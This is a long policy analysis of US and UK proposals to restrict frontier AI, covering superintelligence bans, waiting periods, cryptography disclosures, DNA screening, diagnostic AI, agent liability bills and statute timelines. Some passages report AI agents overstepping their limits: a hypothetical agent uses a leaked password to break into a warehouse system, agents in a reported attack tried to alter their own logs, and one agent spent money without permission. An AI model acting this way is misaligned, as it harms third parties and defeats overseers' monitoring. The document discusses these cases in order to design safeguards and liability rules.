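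The strongest argument for some kind of delay is that safety research takes time, and developers need enough time at every stage to make the next set of systems safe. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, makes this argument, which doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives. In a small example, Anthropic recently postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved staff to security work. They found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. Anthropic did not publish how serious these were, but a company in a hurry might have left many of them for later.

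### What the bills would prohibit

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, goes much further. They introduced it in September 2026, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. It has three main parts:

- a permanent ban on superintelligence;
- a ban on systems with any of six "precursor" characteristics that could lead to superintelligence;
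- a pause on advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has rules and a process for reviewing models.

*Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. The European Union uses the same threshold. Critics quoted by Hot Air say today's frontier models are trained with about 10^27 operations, a hundred times more, so the pause would also stop companies well behind the leaders. After the pause, developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system.

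People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as forced dissolution. That would deter a company, but a dissolved developer's model parameters would still exist, and its former staff would still know how to train more models. The new department could supervise the destruction of a superintelligent system, but Congress should also require someone to secure the company's other models while it closes.

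Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, supports that bill and has announced a narrower one, the Human Control Over AI Act. It would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to Stan (2026) in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* describes the ban's target as AI that can improve itself and change its objectives without human input. A new agency would write and enforce safety rules, and auditors inside every frontier company would report directly to it. Developers who disabled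 safeguards, kill switches or activity logs could face criminal charges.

| | Amodei's waiting period | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Khanna's planned bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Using a new model to improve later ones | Superintelligence, its precursors and advanced AI development | AI that improves itself without people |
| Trigger | A significantly more capable frontier model | Capabilities for the bans; 10^25 operations for the pause | The ability to self-improve |
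| Duration | 60 to 90 days for each model, or longer if an agency decides | Permanent for superintelligence, temporary for the pause | Temporary |
| What ends it | The passage of time | An act of Congress for the ban; a working department with rules for the pause | Federal safeguards |

Both temporary restrictions would give the executive branch a lot of control over how long they last. A president could end the pause by having the new department publish a few weak rules, or prolong it by leaving the department without a leader. Congress could reduce this risk by writing into the statute minimum requirements for the rules and a date on which it must vote on whether to continue the pause.

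Another possible condition is agreement among experts and the public. In March 2026 Sanders published the text of an *AI Data Center Moratorium*, which quotes a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely. Safety is the right criterion, but a court could not tell when this condition had been met. Scientists might never reach a consensus, and public support can change within a month.

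The Labour MP Alex Sobel has also proposed a ban in Britain. It would affect Google DeepMind's work in London but could not stop Google from doing the same work in California.

### Do the definitions cover the right systems?

Casar wants the next Congress to pass a "skinny bill" that deals only with recursive self-improvement, and thinks some Republicans might support it. The existing bill offers little help in drafting one. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) notes that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it.

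The bill relies on its list of precursors instead. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one precursor, inside or outside a company. According to Reason, this would outlaw the leading companies' current models. The sponsors say in their press release that AI models "can automate research to build smarter AI", and METR's findings at Anthropic also suggest that current models have this capacity. Lawyers could argue over whether doubling the speed of progress counts as "greatly" accelerating it, but "automate" has no such qualifier.

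The ban on possession could apply to many people outside the frontier companies. If an open-weight model can automate part of AI research, a student who has downloaded it possesses a banned system. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so the student might be at risk even without meaning to break the law.

The sponsors may well want to stop current models. Casar said the bill would immediately halt the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a developer might be able to keep a modified model. But AI research consists largely of programming and running experiments, so a developer would struggle to remove a model's ability to do AI research without making it worse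 at other software work.

The definition of superintelligence has the opposite problem, and its wording has varied. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The later press release covers only AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". The first version arguably describes some models already on sale. Under the second, an AI system could design its successors better than any human researcher and still be legal, as long as it didn't exceed human performance in most domains. It might build a far more capable system before it met the definition itself.

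Both versions also cover AI capable of overthrowing the government or disempowering humanity. This criterion is closer to the harm the sponsors fear, but no laboratory can safely run a realistic test for it.

Khanna's definition could also apply too late. IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty* reports that he described the target on television as "AI that can train itself" and said nobody can build it yet. A ban on such AI would leave existing products alone. But a company could have agents do nearly all the research and keep one employee to approve each training run. If that approval counts as human input, the ban would never apply, even if the employee approved every request within seconds.

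| Definition | Covers today's leading models? | Covers an AI that excels only at AI research? |
|---|---|---|
| Can automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Probably | Yes |
| Matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks | Arguably | Probably not |
| Exceeds people across most domains | No | No |
| Can train itself without people | No | Only if people have no part in the work |

A narrow bill would work better if it regulated what companies let AI do rather than what a model could do. For example, it could ban companies from letting an AI system start a frontier training run, choose the training goals or change its own monitoring unless a named person has reviewed and approved the decision. Inspectors could compare the approvals with the records and ask the reviewer to explain them. A company could tell at any time whether it was breaking the law, though the bill would not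 settle how fast AI should progress.

### Licensing by charter

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, has proposed renewable federal charters for AI companies. A charter would permit a company to operate and would expire unless the government extended it. The company would have to show that it deserved another term, so officials would not have to prove that a particular model was about to cause a catastrophe.

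A charter covers everything a company does, including research on models it never releases, so it avoids many arguments about which model meets which definition. But if a charter lasted two years, a company that renewed it just before automating its research could build several generations of models before the next review. Congress could address this by requiring an early review whenever a company takes a specified step, such as letting agents start large training runs.

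Refusing to renew a charter would close a company, so officials might hesitate to do it over a serious but fixable problem. A charter law would therefore need lesser penalties, such as renewal for a shorter term. It would also need the same protections against abuse as an emergency order, because a hostile administration might be too willing to refuse renewal.

### Enforcement, competition and China

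Scientific American (2026) reports Anthropic's view that a pause would need the leading companies to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed down. Enforcing a waiting period also requires evidence, but one country can collect much of it. Inspectors could check which models had access to research computers, and embedded evaluators could interview staff. They would find it much easier to detect a thousand agents running experiments than an engineer asking a new model for advice.

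Critics also argue that a slowdown would help the leading companies, and some distrust Amodei's warnings. Blaze Media's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) points out that OpenAI withheld its GPT-2 model in 2019, when Amodei was research director, over fears about fake news and spam that now look exaggerated. That is a reason to ask for evidence to support the current warnings, and the Hugging Face attack provides some. Hot Air quotes a claim that model legislation from Anthropic sets the frontier at 10^25 operations, which would be hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise to spare smaller companies.

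Whether a waiting period favours the leading company depends on what the law compares a new model with. If a model has to wait when it is significantly better than anything else on the market, only the leader waits and its rivals can catch up. If it has to wait when it is better than the same company's last model, every company waits and the leader keeps its position. The first version is fairer to newcomers, but it would let a company close behind the leader automate its research without delay.

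The most common objection in Congress concerns China. Speaker Mike Johnson warned that the United States would "lose the race to China", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026). There is some basis for his warning. Hot Air reports that a Chinese model published in November came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index, and that 33 Chinese researchers have published a road map towards recursive self-improvement.

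Supporters of a slowdown have several replies. Khanna argues that the Chinese government, which keeps tight control over its society, has even more to fear from AI that nobody can control. China's AI safety framework warns about self-accelerating progress. Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips so that Chinese developers stay behind while American ones take more care, and thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests.

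Even 60 days is long enough to matter in the situation the waiting period is designed for, though people sometimes argue otherwise. In the earlier example, an American company with a 90-day wait completes three rounds a year while an unrestricted foreign rival completes 12. If the two started level, the rival would soon be far ahead. The case for a unilateral wait therefore depends on the rival being slower, because it has fewer chips or has automated less of its research. Congress could let the agency shorten the wait if that changed. A pause with no fixed end carries a larger risk, since a rival could keep advancing for as long as it lasted.

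### Lost benefits, and the case that a wait is too weak

Amodei rejects a full pause partly because of what AI could do for medicine. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A waiting period would harm patients relatively little, since hospitals could use a new model before it was allowed to do research, though later models would arrive more slowly. A permanent ban would block even superintelligence that researchers had learned to make safe, unless Congress repealed the ban. Some people who want a long delay still hope for AI's benefits. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers".

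thezvi would like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. If he would, his disagreement with Sanders is mainly about China and verification. If he wouldn't, it is about whether companies can build such systems safely at all, and no treaty would resolve it.

Other critics think Amodei's proposal would achieve very little. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, said in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) that nothing in it would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". On the figures above, he is right about a 14-day wait, and probably about a wait of 60 to 90 days if companies overlap their models. But Ball and other signatories of the July letter accept some acceleration, so they disagree with Yoon about the goal as well as the method.

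Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to deciding model by model. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be, so official approval could amount to "safety-washing". This objection applies more to Amodei's blocking power than to the wait itself, which requires no judgment about danger. It also applies to the end of the Sanders pause, when the new department would have to judge each model in the same way.

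Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. Bullock says the only federal bill its lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft in October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only for imminent catastrophic harm. He suggests that someone write the strong bill Amodei's essay describes and ask Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill.

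## Rules for AI agents that outperform experts in particular fields

A waiting period would delay future models but would not change what current models can do. These models already outperform specialists in code-breaking and parts of cybersecurity, while failing at some routine professional work. An agent can cause harm without being good at everything, so lawmakers also need rules for the fields where AI outperforms experts.

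Audits, stop orders and other rules on developers cover every field at once, but they do little about foreign laboratories or open-weight models that thousands of people have already downloaded. Field-specific measures, such as securing hospital computers against AI attacks, give some protection no matter who built the model. They can't replace rules on developers, though, because they only work against dangers that somebody has foreseen.

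### Can defence move as fast as attack?

The right measures for a field depend on whether defenders can keep up when AI speeds up both attack and defense. Chan and colleagues argue that in largely digital fields, threats and countermeasures could both develop at the speed of AI. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

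Even in software, writing a repair is only part of the defence. Suppose the maker of a widely used program announces a flaw. Attackers need 20 days to exploit it, the maker needs 10 days to write a repair, and hospitals and water companies take another 60 days to test and install the repair.

| | Attack ready | Repair written | Repair installed | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | Day 20 | Day 10 | Day 70 | 50 |
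| AI makes attack and repair ten times faster | Day 2 | Day 1 | Day 61 | 59 |
| The same, with installation in 5 days | Day 2 | Day 1 | Day 6 | 4 |

Speeding up attackers and defenders equally leaves the hospitals worse off, because installing fixes takes as long as before. *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in May 2025 that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had shrunk to days. Governments can help by speeding up installation or by giving defenders a head start. In the second row, giving defenders 59 days' notice would close the gap.

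In biology the slow part is much longer. Suppose an engineered virus has infected 100 people when doctors detect it, and total infections double every ten days. Designing a vaccine takes 20 days, and testing, making and distributing it takes another 180. By then about 105 million people have caught the virus, if nothing else slows it. If AI cuts the design time to one day, the figure falls to 28 million. If governments have also halved the 180 days by preparing factories and trials in advance, it falls to about 55,000. Most of the benefit comes from work that has to start before the outbreak, and keeping the attacker from making the virus is safer still.

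### The cryptography disclosures

Much of the internet's encryption relies on mathematical problems that no known method can solve in a reasonable time. On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics while testing unreleased models. Their joint statement, which OpenAI published, doesn't name the affected algorithms. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, consulted it on what to disclose, and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public.

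The weaknesses don't affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, newer algorithms designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. Both companies are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

Officials had responded before the companies went public. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up the same switch. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists the steps, which include finding every use of vulnerable encryption and planning to replace hardware that nobody can update. The NSA and two other agencies also issued a statement for everyone else, but it gave no timelines or technical requirements, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). A hospital manager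 reading it would learn that upgrades were urgent but not which ones to do first.

In Britain, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. He kept the British timetable but said its deadlines "aren't optional".

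About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. The internal networks of large organisations are harder to protect. In LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*, Whitehouse compares the job to preparing for the Y2K bug, when engineers had to update systems worldwide before the year 2000.

The new algorithms may have weaknesses too. In July, Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model had helped researchers find an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. No production system was at risk. On November 30 the company published a separate, theoretical quantum attack on two of the adopted standards. ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* reports that the attack would need far more computing power than any realistic future machine could provide. Experts still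 recommend switching to the new algorithms, along with "cryptographic agility", the ability to replace one algorithm with another quickly. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted in Willison (2026), thinks there could be no better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world is choosing new ones anyway. His optimism depends on at least some of the new algorithms withstanding attack.

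### Notice, early access and deadlines

OpenAI and Anthropic gave the government early notice, but another developer might not. The incident-reporting laws in California and New York would not clearly require such notice, because a mathematical discovery is not a theft, an escape or an injury. Congress could require developers to report, within a few days, any serious weakness their models find in widely used systems.

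If the report goes only to the NSA, the agency may prefer to keep some weaknesses secret, because it breaks into foreign communications as well as protecting American ones. A notice law should therefore also send the report to a defensive agency and limit how long the government can wait before telling the people who maintain the affected system.

Officials could also try to stop the research. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography work, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies appear to be continuing and argue that slowing legitimate research won't keep adversaries from making the same discoveries. A suspension would leave less for hackers to steal, but it would also deprive defenders of early warning. The companies have the better argument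 as long as defenders use that warning to prepare. If a water company waits until 2035 to act on a 2026 warning, attackers have nine years to make the same discoveries. A law could allow the research on condition that developers keep it secure and report what they find.

Defenders can also get the best tools first. In September, OpenAI initially limited the strongest cyber abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). The week before, more than 100 companies had warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026), a period the letter called the "defenders' window" (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026). If developers choose the testers, large customers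 will probably come first. Congress could reserve places for hospitals, utilities and the volunteers who maintain open-source software.

Deadlines for replacing encryption already exist, but they vary. The White House's June executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), sets them for federal agencies. It moved an earlier target from 2035 to 2030 (Skadden, 2026). ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* gives the dates for national security systems, and CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* gives Britain's.

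| Systems | Deadline |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's own | First half of 2027 |
| US national security systems | New commercial purchases from 2027; old systems that can't switch are out by 2030 |
| Most sensitive civilian federal systems | End of 2030 for secret keys, end of 2031 for digital signatures |
| Federal contractors | End of 2030, under a planned rule |
| British organisations | 2031 for the highest priorities, 2035 for everything |
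| US hospitals, banks and utilities | None in the order |

Secret keys come first because attackers can copy encrypted data today and read it once they can break the encryption. If data must stay secret for X years and the old encryption will fail in Z years, an organisation has to finish switching within Z − X years. If a hospital's medical records must stay private for 10 years and their encryption will fail in nine, the result is minus one, so the hospital should have finished switching a year ago. It can't protect the data attackers have already copied, but each month of delay lets them copy more.

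The order only tells agencies to help critical infrastructure owners plan, and all of it depends on money from Congress. Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor warns in Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns* that critical infrastructure and organisations with few resources may struggle to move fast enough. Congress could combine grants with binding deadlines, because a rural water company will probably miss a deadline it has no money to meet and may put off funded work that has no deadline.

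### Biology: screening, countermeasures and drug approval

Companies make synthetic DNA to order and ship it to laboratories. To screen an order, a company compares the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. Screening is a good point at which to stop an attack, because a design on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody makes it.

A careful attacker could split a DNA order between several suppliers, find one that doesn't screen, or buy a machine that makes DNA. AI could also redesign a sequence so that it still works the same way but no longer resembles anything on the screening list. A screening law should therefore cover machine makers as well as suppliers, let suppliers compare suspicious orders, and require software that predicts what a sequence does. Inspectors could place disguised orders to check that screening works. Since AI agents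 can shop online, each order should also name a person whose identity the supplier has verified. The government could put pressure on foreign suppliers by refusing research grants to laboratories that buy from companies that don't screen.

If an attack gets through, medical countermeasures save the most time when governments have prepared for them, for example by paying factories to stay ready and approving trial plans in advance. Masks and better ventilation help from the first day because they work even against a virus that nobody has identified.

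AI may also produce many more useful drugs than regulators can handle. Amodei writes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory process, and he expects AI to overload that process. For example, if an agency with enough staff to review 50 candidates a year began receiving 150 a year, it would have 300 waiting after three years, which is six years' work.

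Amodei wants agencies to decide now what evidence would let AI analysis replace slower steps, such as testing a drug's toxicity in several animal species or choosing the dose. He also suggests synthetic control arms, which would reduce the number of patients a trial must recruit. His company would benefit, but agencies could check whether AI analysis is an adequate replacement by running the old and new methods side by side and dropping the old one only when the results agree.

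Better drugs would also help, because a standard trial of a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients. But small trials miss rare harms. To have a 95% chance of seeing a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 people. Faster approval should therefore come with compulsory monitoring after the drug goes on sale.

### What a medical test score settles

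On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, its AI system for diagnosis. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before they gave a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians were right 47% of the time.

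The second result is more important for lawmakers, because generalists would normally send a very hard case to a specialist. Together, the two results make it difficult to defend a law that bans such systems from diagnosis entirely. They don't show how well the system would perform with a patient who is confused or leaves out a symptom. A simple score also counts a missed heart attack the same as a missed minor infection.

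A regulator could license a diagnostic AI system in stages. Hospitals would first run it in the background and compare its diagnoses with what happened to the patients. If it did well, the regulator could approve it for particular conditions and require new evidence whenever the developer changed the model substantially.

The study's results don't establish who is responsible for the 20 in 100 typical cases that the system gets wrong. A medical board can discipline a doctor, but revoking a system's licence doesn't compensate a patient. Lawmakers could reasonably hold the hospital responsible for how it used the system and the developer responsible for defects in it. If the results hold up in practice, a hospital that ignores the system might one day be negligent too. Regulators should also watch for shared errors, because a mistake in one model could affect every hospital that uses it at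 once.

### Four bills on AI agents

Other agents spend money, change records and log into computers. They can harm their own users. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives the example of OpenAI's experimental agent Operator, which reportedly spent a user's money without permission. It is harder to know what to do for strangers, who never agreed to deal with an agent.

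Four proposals in Congress deal with agents, all described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Two are about liability. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1. Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). It was still a draft on October 7, according to *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026).

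The other two are mainly about standards. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, would have NIST write guidelines on how organisations track agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do, WLRN reports. Democratic Senator Mark Warner released a draft of the AI AGENT Act on June 29 (DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026)). It would let verified agents use major online platforms on behalf of consumers. Its main aim is competition, and his office's *AI AGENT Act* (2026) warns of a market that a few large companies dominate.

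| Bill | Main tool | Who has duties | Would it help a victim get paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Criminal and civil liability for hacking | Developers and operators | Yes, if the company was at fault |
| CLAIM Act | Easier lawsuits | Mainly developers | Yes |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | NIST standards | Companies seeking new federal contracts; voluntary for most others | Only indirectly |
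| AI AGENT Act | Certification and proof of identity | Agent providers and platforms | Only indirectly |

### One accident under existing law

Halden, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, sells a model to Marlow, a freight company. Marlow tells an agent running on it to find space for 40 containers. The only suitable warehouse, Eastquay, is full. The agent finds a password that an Eastquay employee left in public code, logs in, cancels other customers' bookings and crashes the system. Eastquay spends $200,000 on repairs and loses $2.8 million in business, though nobody at Marlow or Halden wanted this to happen.

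Marlow can't simply blame the agent. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that American agency law treats a program as a tool of the person using it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for the wrong answer it gave. But Eastquay still has to show that someone used or built the tool wrongly.

The federal hacking law allows lawsuits over losses of at least $5,000, but it covers intentional access, and neither Marlow nor Halden knew what the agent was doing. Eastquay would have a stronger claim in negligence, where it must prove that a company owed it a duty of care, failed in that duty and caused a loss the law compensates. Marlow may have failed in that duty by giving the agent more access than it needed or by ignoring an alert. Halden may have done so by selling the model after seeing it use stray passwords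 in tests.

Even then, many American courts don't let strangers recover purely financial losses through negligence claims. Eastquay might recover the $200,000 but not the other $2.8 million. Product liability has a similar limit, and it is less settled whether software counts as a product. In 2025, a Florida federal court let product liability claims against a chatbot company proceed. The AI LEAD Act would settle the question by classifying AI systems as products (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025).

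Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers now uses contracts that make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Eastquay never signed such a contract, so it can still sue Halden. But Halden could use a similar clause to make Marlow pay the damages, even though only Halden can retrain the model. Congress could void these clauses where the developer already knew about the defect.

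### The same accident under the bills

Under the AI Agent Accountability Act, Halden would be liable if it failed to add reasonable safeguards despite knowing, or having reason to know, that its model could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Any frontier developer has reason to know that by now, so the case would depend on whether Halden's safeguards were reasonable. Executives could go to prison, and the federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop the activity.

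Marlow's position is less clear. MeriTalk describes the test as knowingly running an agent that "recklessly" causes damage. In law, recklessness normally means ignoring a known risk, and it is hard to say what that means for software. If a court looked only at the agent's behaviour, Marlow could be guilty just for running it. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley himself refers to users who deploy agents recklessly. The statute should use that wording, which is fairer because it makes guilt depend on what Marlow's staff knew.

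The CLAIM Act would help Eastquay most if it let strangers recover financial losses from developers. Without that provision, the easier lawsuit might still be worth only $200,000.

NIST standards could give courts a definition of reasonable safeguards. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told senators on September 30 that agents do too much, too quickly, for people to supervise in detail (Krishnan, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, 2026). Requiring a person to check every action would therefore be unworkable, but a standard could require narrow permissions and monitoring that pauses an agent when it uses an unfamiliar password. The Stop Rogue AI Act would give NIST a year after the bill became law to write its standards (Axios, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

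Under Warner's bill, an agent with a certificate from a recognised body would be presumed to comply, though an opponent could rebut this with evidence. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill leaves open who is liable when an agent exceeds its authority. Congress should state that a certificate proves compliance with the bill's own rules and doesn't excuse carelessness towards Eastquay.

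Critics of liability worry about competition with China, a concern Republican Senator Joni Ernst raised at the September hearing. Juries can also be harsh in hindsight, and one large verdict may put a small developer out of business. These concerns are better reasons to define reasonable care clearly than to leave Eastquay to pay for an accident it did little to cause.

### Proof, insurance and "law-following" agents

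None of this helps Eastquay if it can't find out whose agent broke in. If victims can trace only one such attack in four, a company expects to pay an average of $750,000 for each $3 million accident, which gives it too little reason to prevent one. If verified identities raised the share to nine in ten, the company would expect to pay $2.7 million. But an agent that steals a password can also hide its identity, so the platforms and cloud companies it passes through would need to keep records too.

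Eastquay then has to prove why the agent did it. Halden will blame Marlow's instructions, and Marlow will blame Halden's training. Running the agent again may not show which company is right, because the same model can act differently on the same task. Congress could require both companies to keep logs and give them to the victim's lawyers. If a company has lost its logs, the court could presume that they would have shown fault. The companies must keep the logs where the agent can't edit them, since some agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to alter theirs.

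Compulsory insurance would ensure there was money to compensate victims. Insurers might also charge careless operators more, as they do with drivers. But AI accidents may happen together, which would make them harder to insure. If 1,000 operators each have a 1% chance a year of a $3 million accident, an insurer expects to pay about $30 million a year, and if the accidents are independent it will rarely pay twice that. If all the operators use the same model and one flaw affects every copy, the average is still $30 million, but each year the insurer has a 1% chance of paying $3 billion and otherwise pays nothing. Few insurers would accept that risk without a cap on their losses or government backing.

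It would be better if the agent refused to break in. A "law-following" agent is one that its developer has designed to obey the law even when breaking it would help the user. This approach is attractive because it could prevent harm before it happens, but a general duty to obey the law would be hard to test because laws differ between countries and lawyers disagree about many of them. Knowing the law also doesn't ensure that an agent will obey it, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

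Lawmakers could start with a few rules that need little interpretation. For example, an agent must not use a password that nobody gave it, must not disable monitoring, and must stop and ask a person when a task seems to require breaking either rule. Evaluators could leave passwords in thousands of simulated offices and count how often the agent uses one.

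## Keeping a statute up to date, and whether states may go further

A ban on using stolen passwords suits the AI agents of 2026. Later agents may find ways to break into a computer without a password, and somebody will then have to change the rule. If only Congress can change it, the history of the FRONTIER Act gives some idea of how long that could take.

### From a draft to a duty

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft, on June 4, 2026. Saxena reports that as a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, because it also covered research funding, school lessons and job training. The sponsors split it up, and eleven bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced on July 23, seven weeks after the draft, and added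 a power to stop dangerous models.

Then progress slowed. In mid-September, 107 Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards, but none of the bills had reached the House floor. Obernolte, who still hoped for a vote in December, called the process "frustratingly slow". Lau and colleagues report that by the start of December, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

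Trahan may advance the bill without him. In June the two had argued that AI policy lasts only if both parties write it (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). A Democratic bill could pass the new House sooner, but it would still need Republican votes in the Senate and probably President Trump's signature. At a debate on December 1, two of the three speakers doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

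Most of the Act's duties start some time after the president signs it. The table applies the delays in the July text to two possible signing dates, including December 31, 2026, which is about the earliest possible. The last row assumes that officials license the first verifier six months after writing the licensing rules.

| What starts | Delay in the Act | Signed December 31, 2026 | Signed December 1, 2027 |
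|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency orders, reports on newly released models, limits on state laws | None | At once | At once |
| Incident-reporting system, minimum rules for safety frameworks | Up to 180 days | June 29, 2027 | May 29, 2028 |
| Published frameworks, yearly audits, registration | One year | December 31, 2027 | December 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for the largest developers to hire a verifier | One year after the first licence | December 2028 | November 2029 |

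On the faster timetable, 19 months would pass between the June draft and the first compulsory frameworks. If training efficiency keeps doubling every 4.5 months, developers could by then train an equally capable model with about an eighteenth of the computation needed in June. On the slower timetable, they would need about a hundredth.

Officials could easily miss the 180-day deadlines. For each set of rules they have to publish a proposal, collect comments, answer the important ones and issue a final version, which often takes more than a year. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Under Secretary who must issue the rules appears in a single line of the definitions. The July text authorises no budget or special hiring powers for the office. The June draft, which gave the job to CAISI, provided both, including permission to pay technical experts above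 the normal government scale.

Frameworks and audits would still be due after a year even if the rules were late. The verifier duty is easier to block because it depends on a licence, so an administration could keep it from starting by never licensing anyone. Congress could prevent that by setting a fixed start date.

### Letting an agency fill in the details

Congress can write a broad duty and let officials decide what it requires. The FRONTIER Act lists the subjects a safety framework must cover, and the Under Secretary sets minimum requirements and reviews them every year. If researchers found a better way to test whether a model sabotages its developer's work, officials could require it without a new statute.

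But this gives important decisions to an unelected official. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, which every other under secretary in the department needs. A Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 also ended the protections that kept presidents from dismissing agency officials, so Congress can no longer count on an agency to resist a president.

Courts have narrowed what agencies can do under broadly worded statutes. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political importance.

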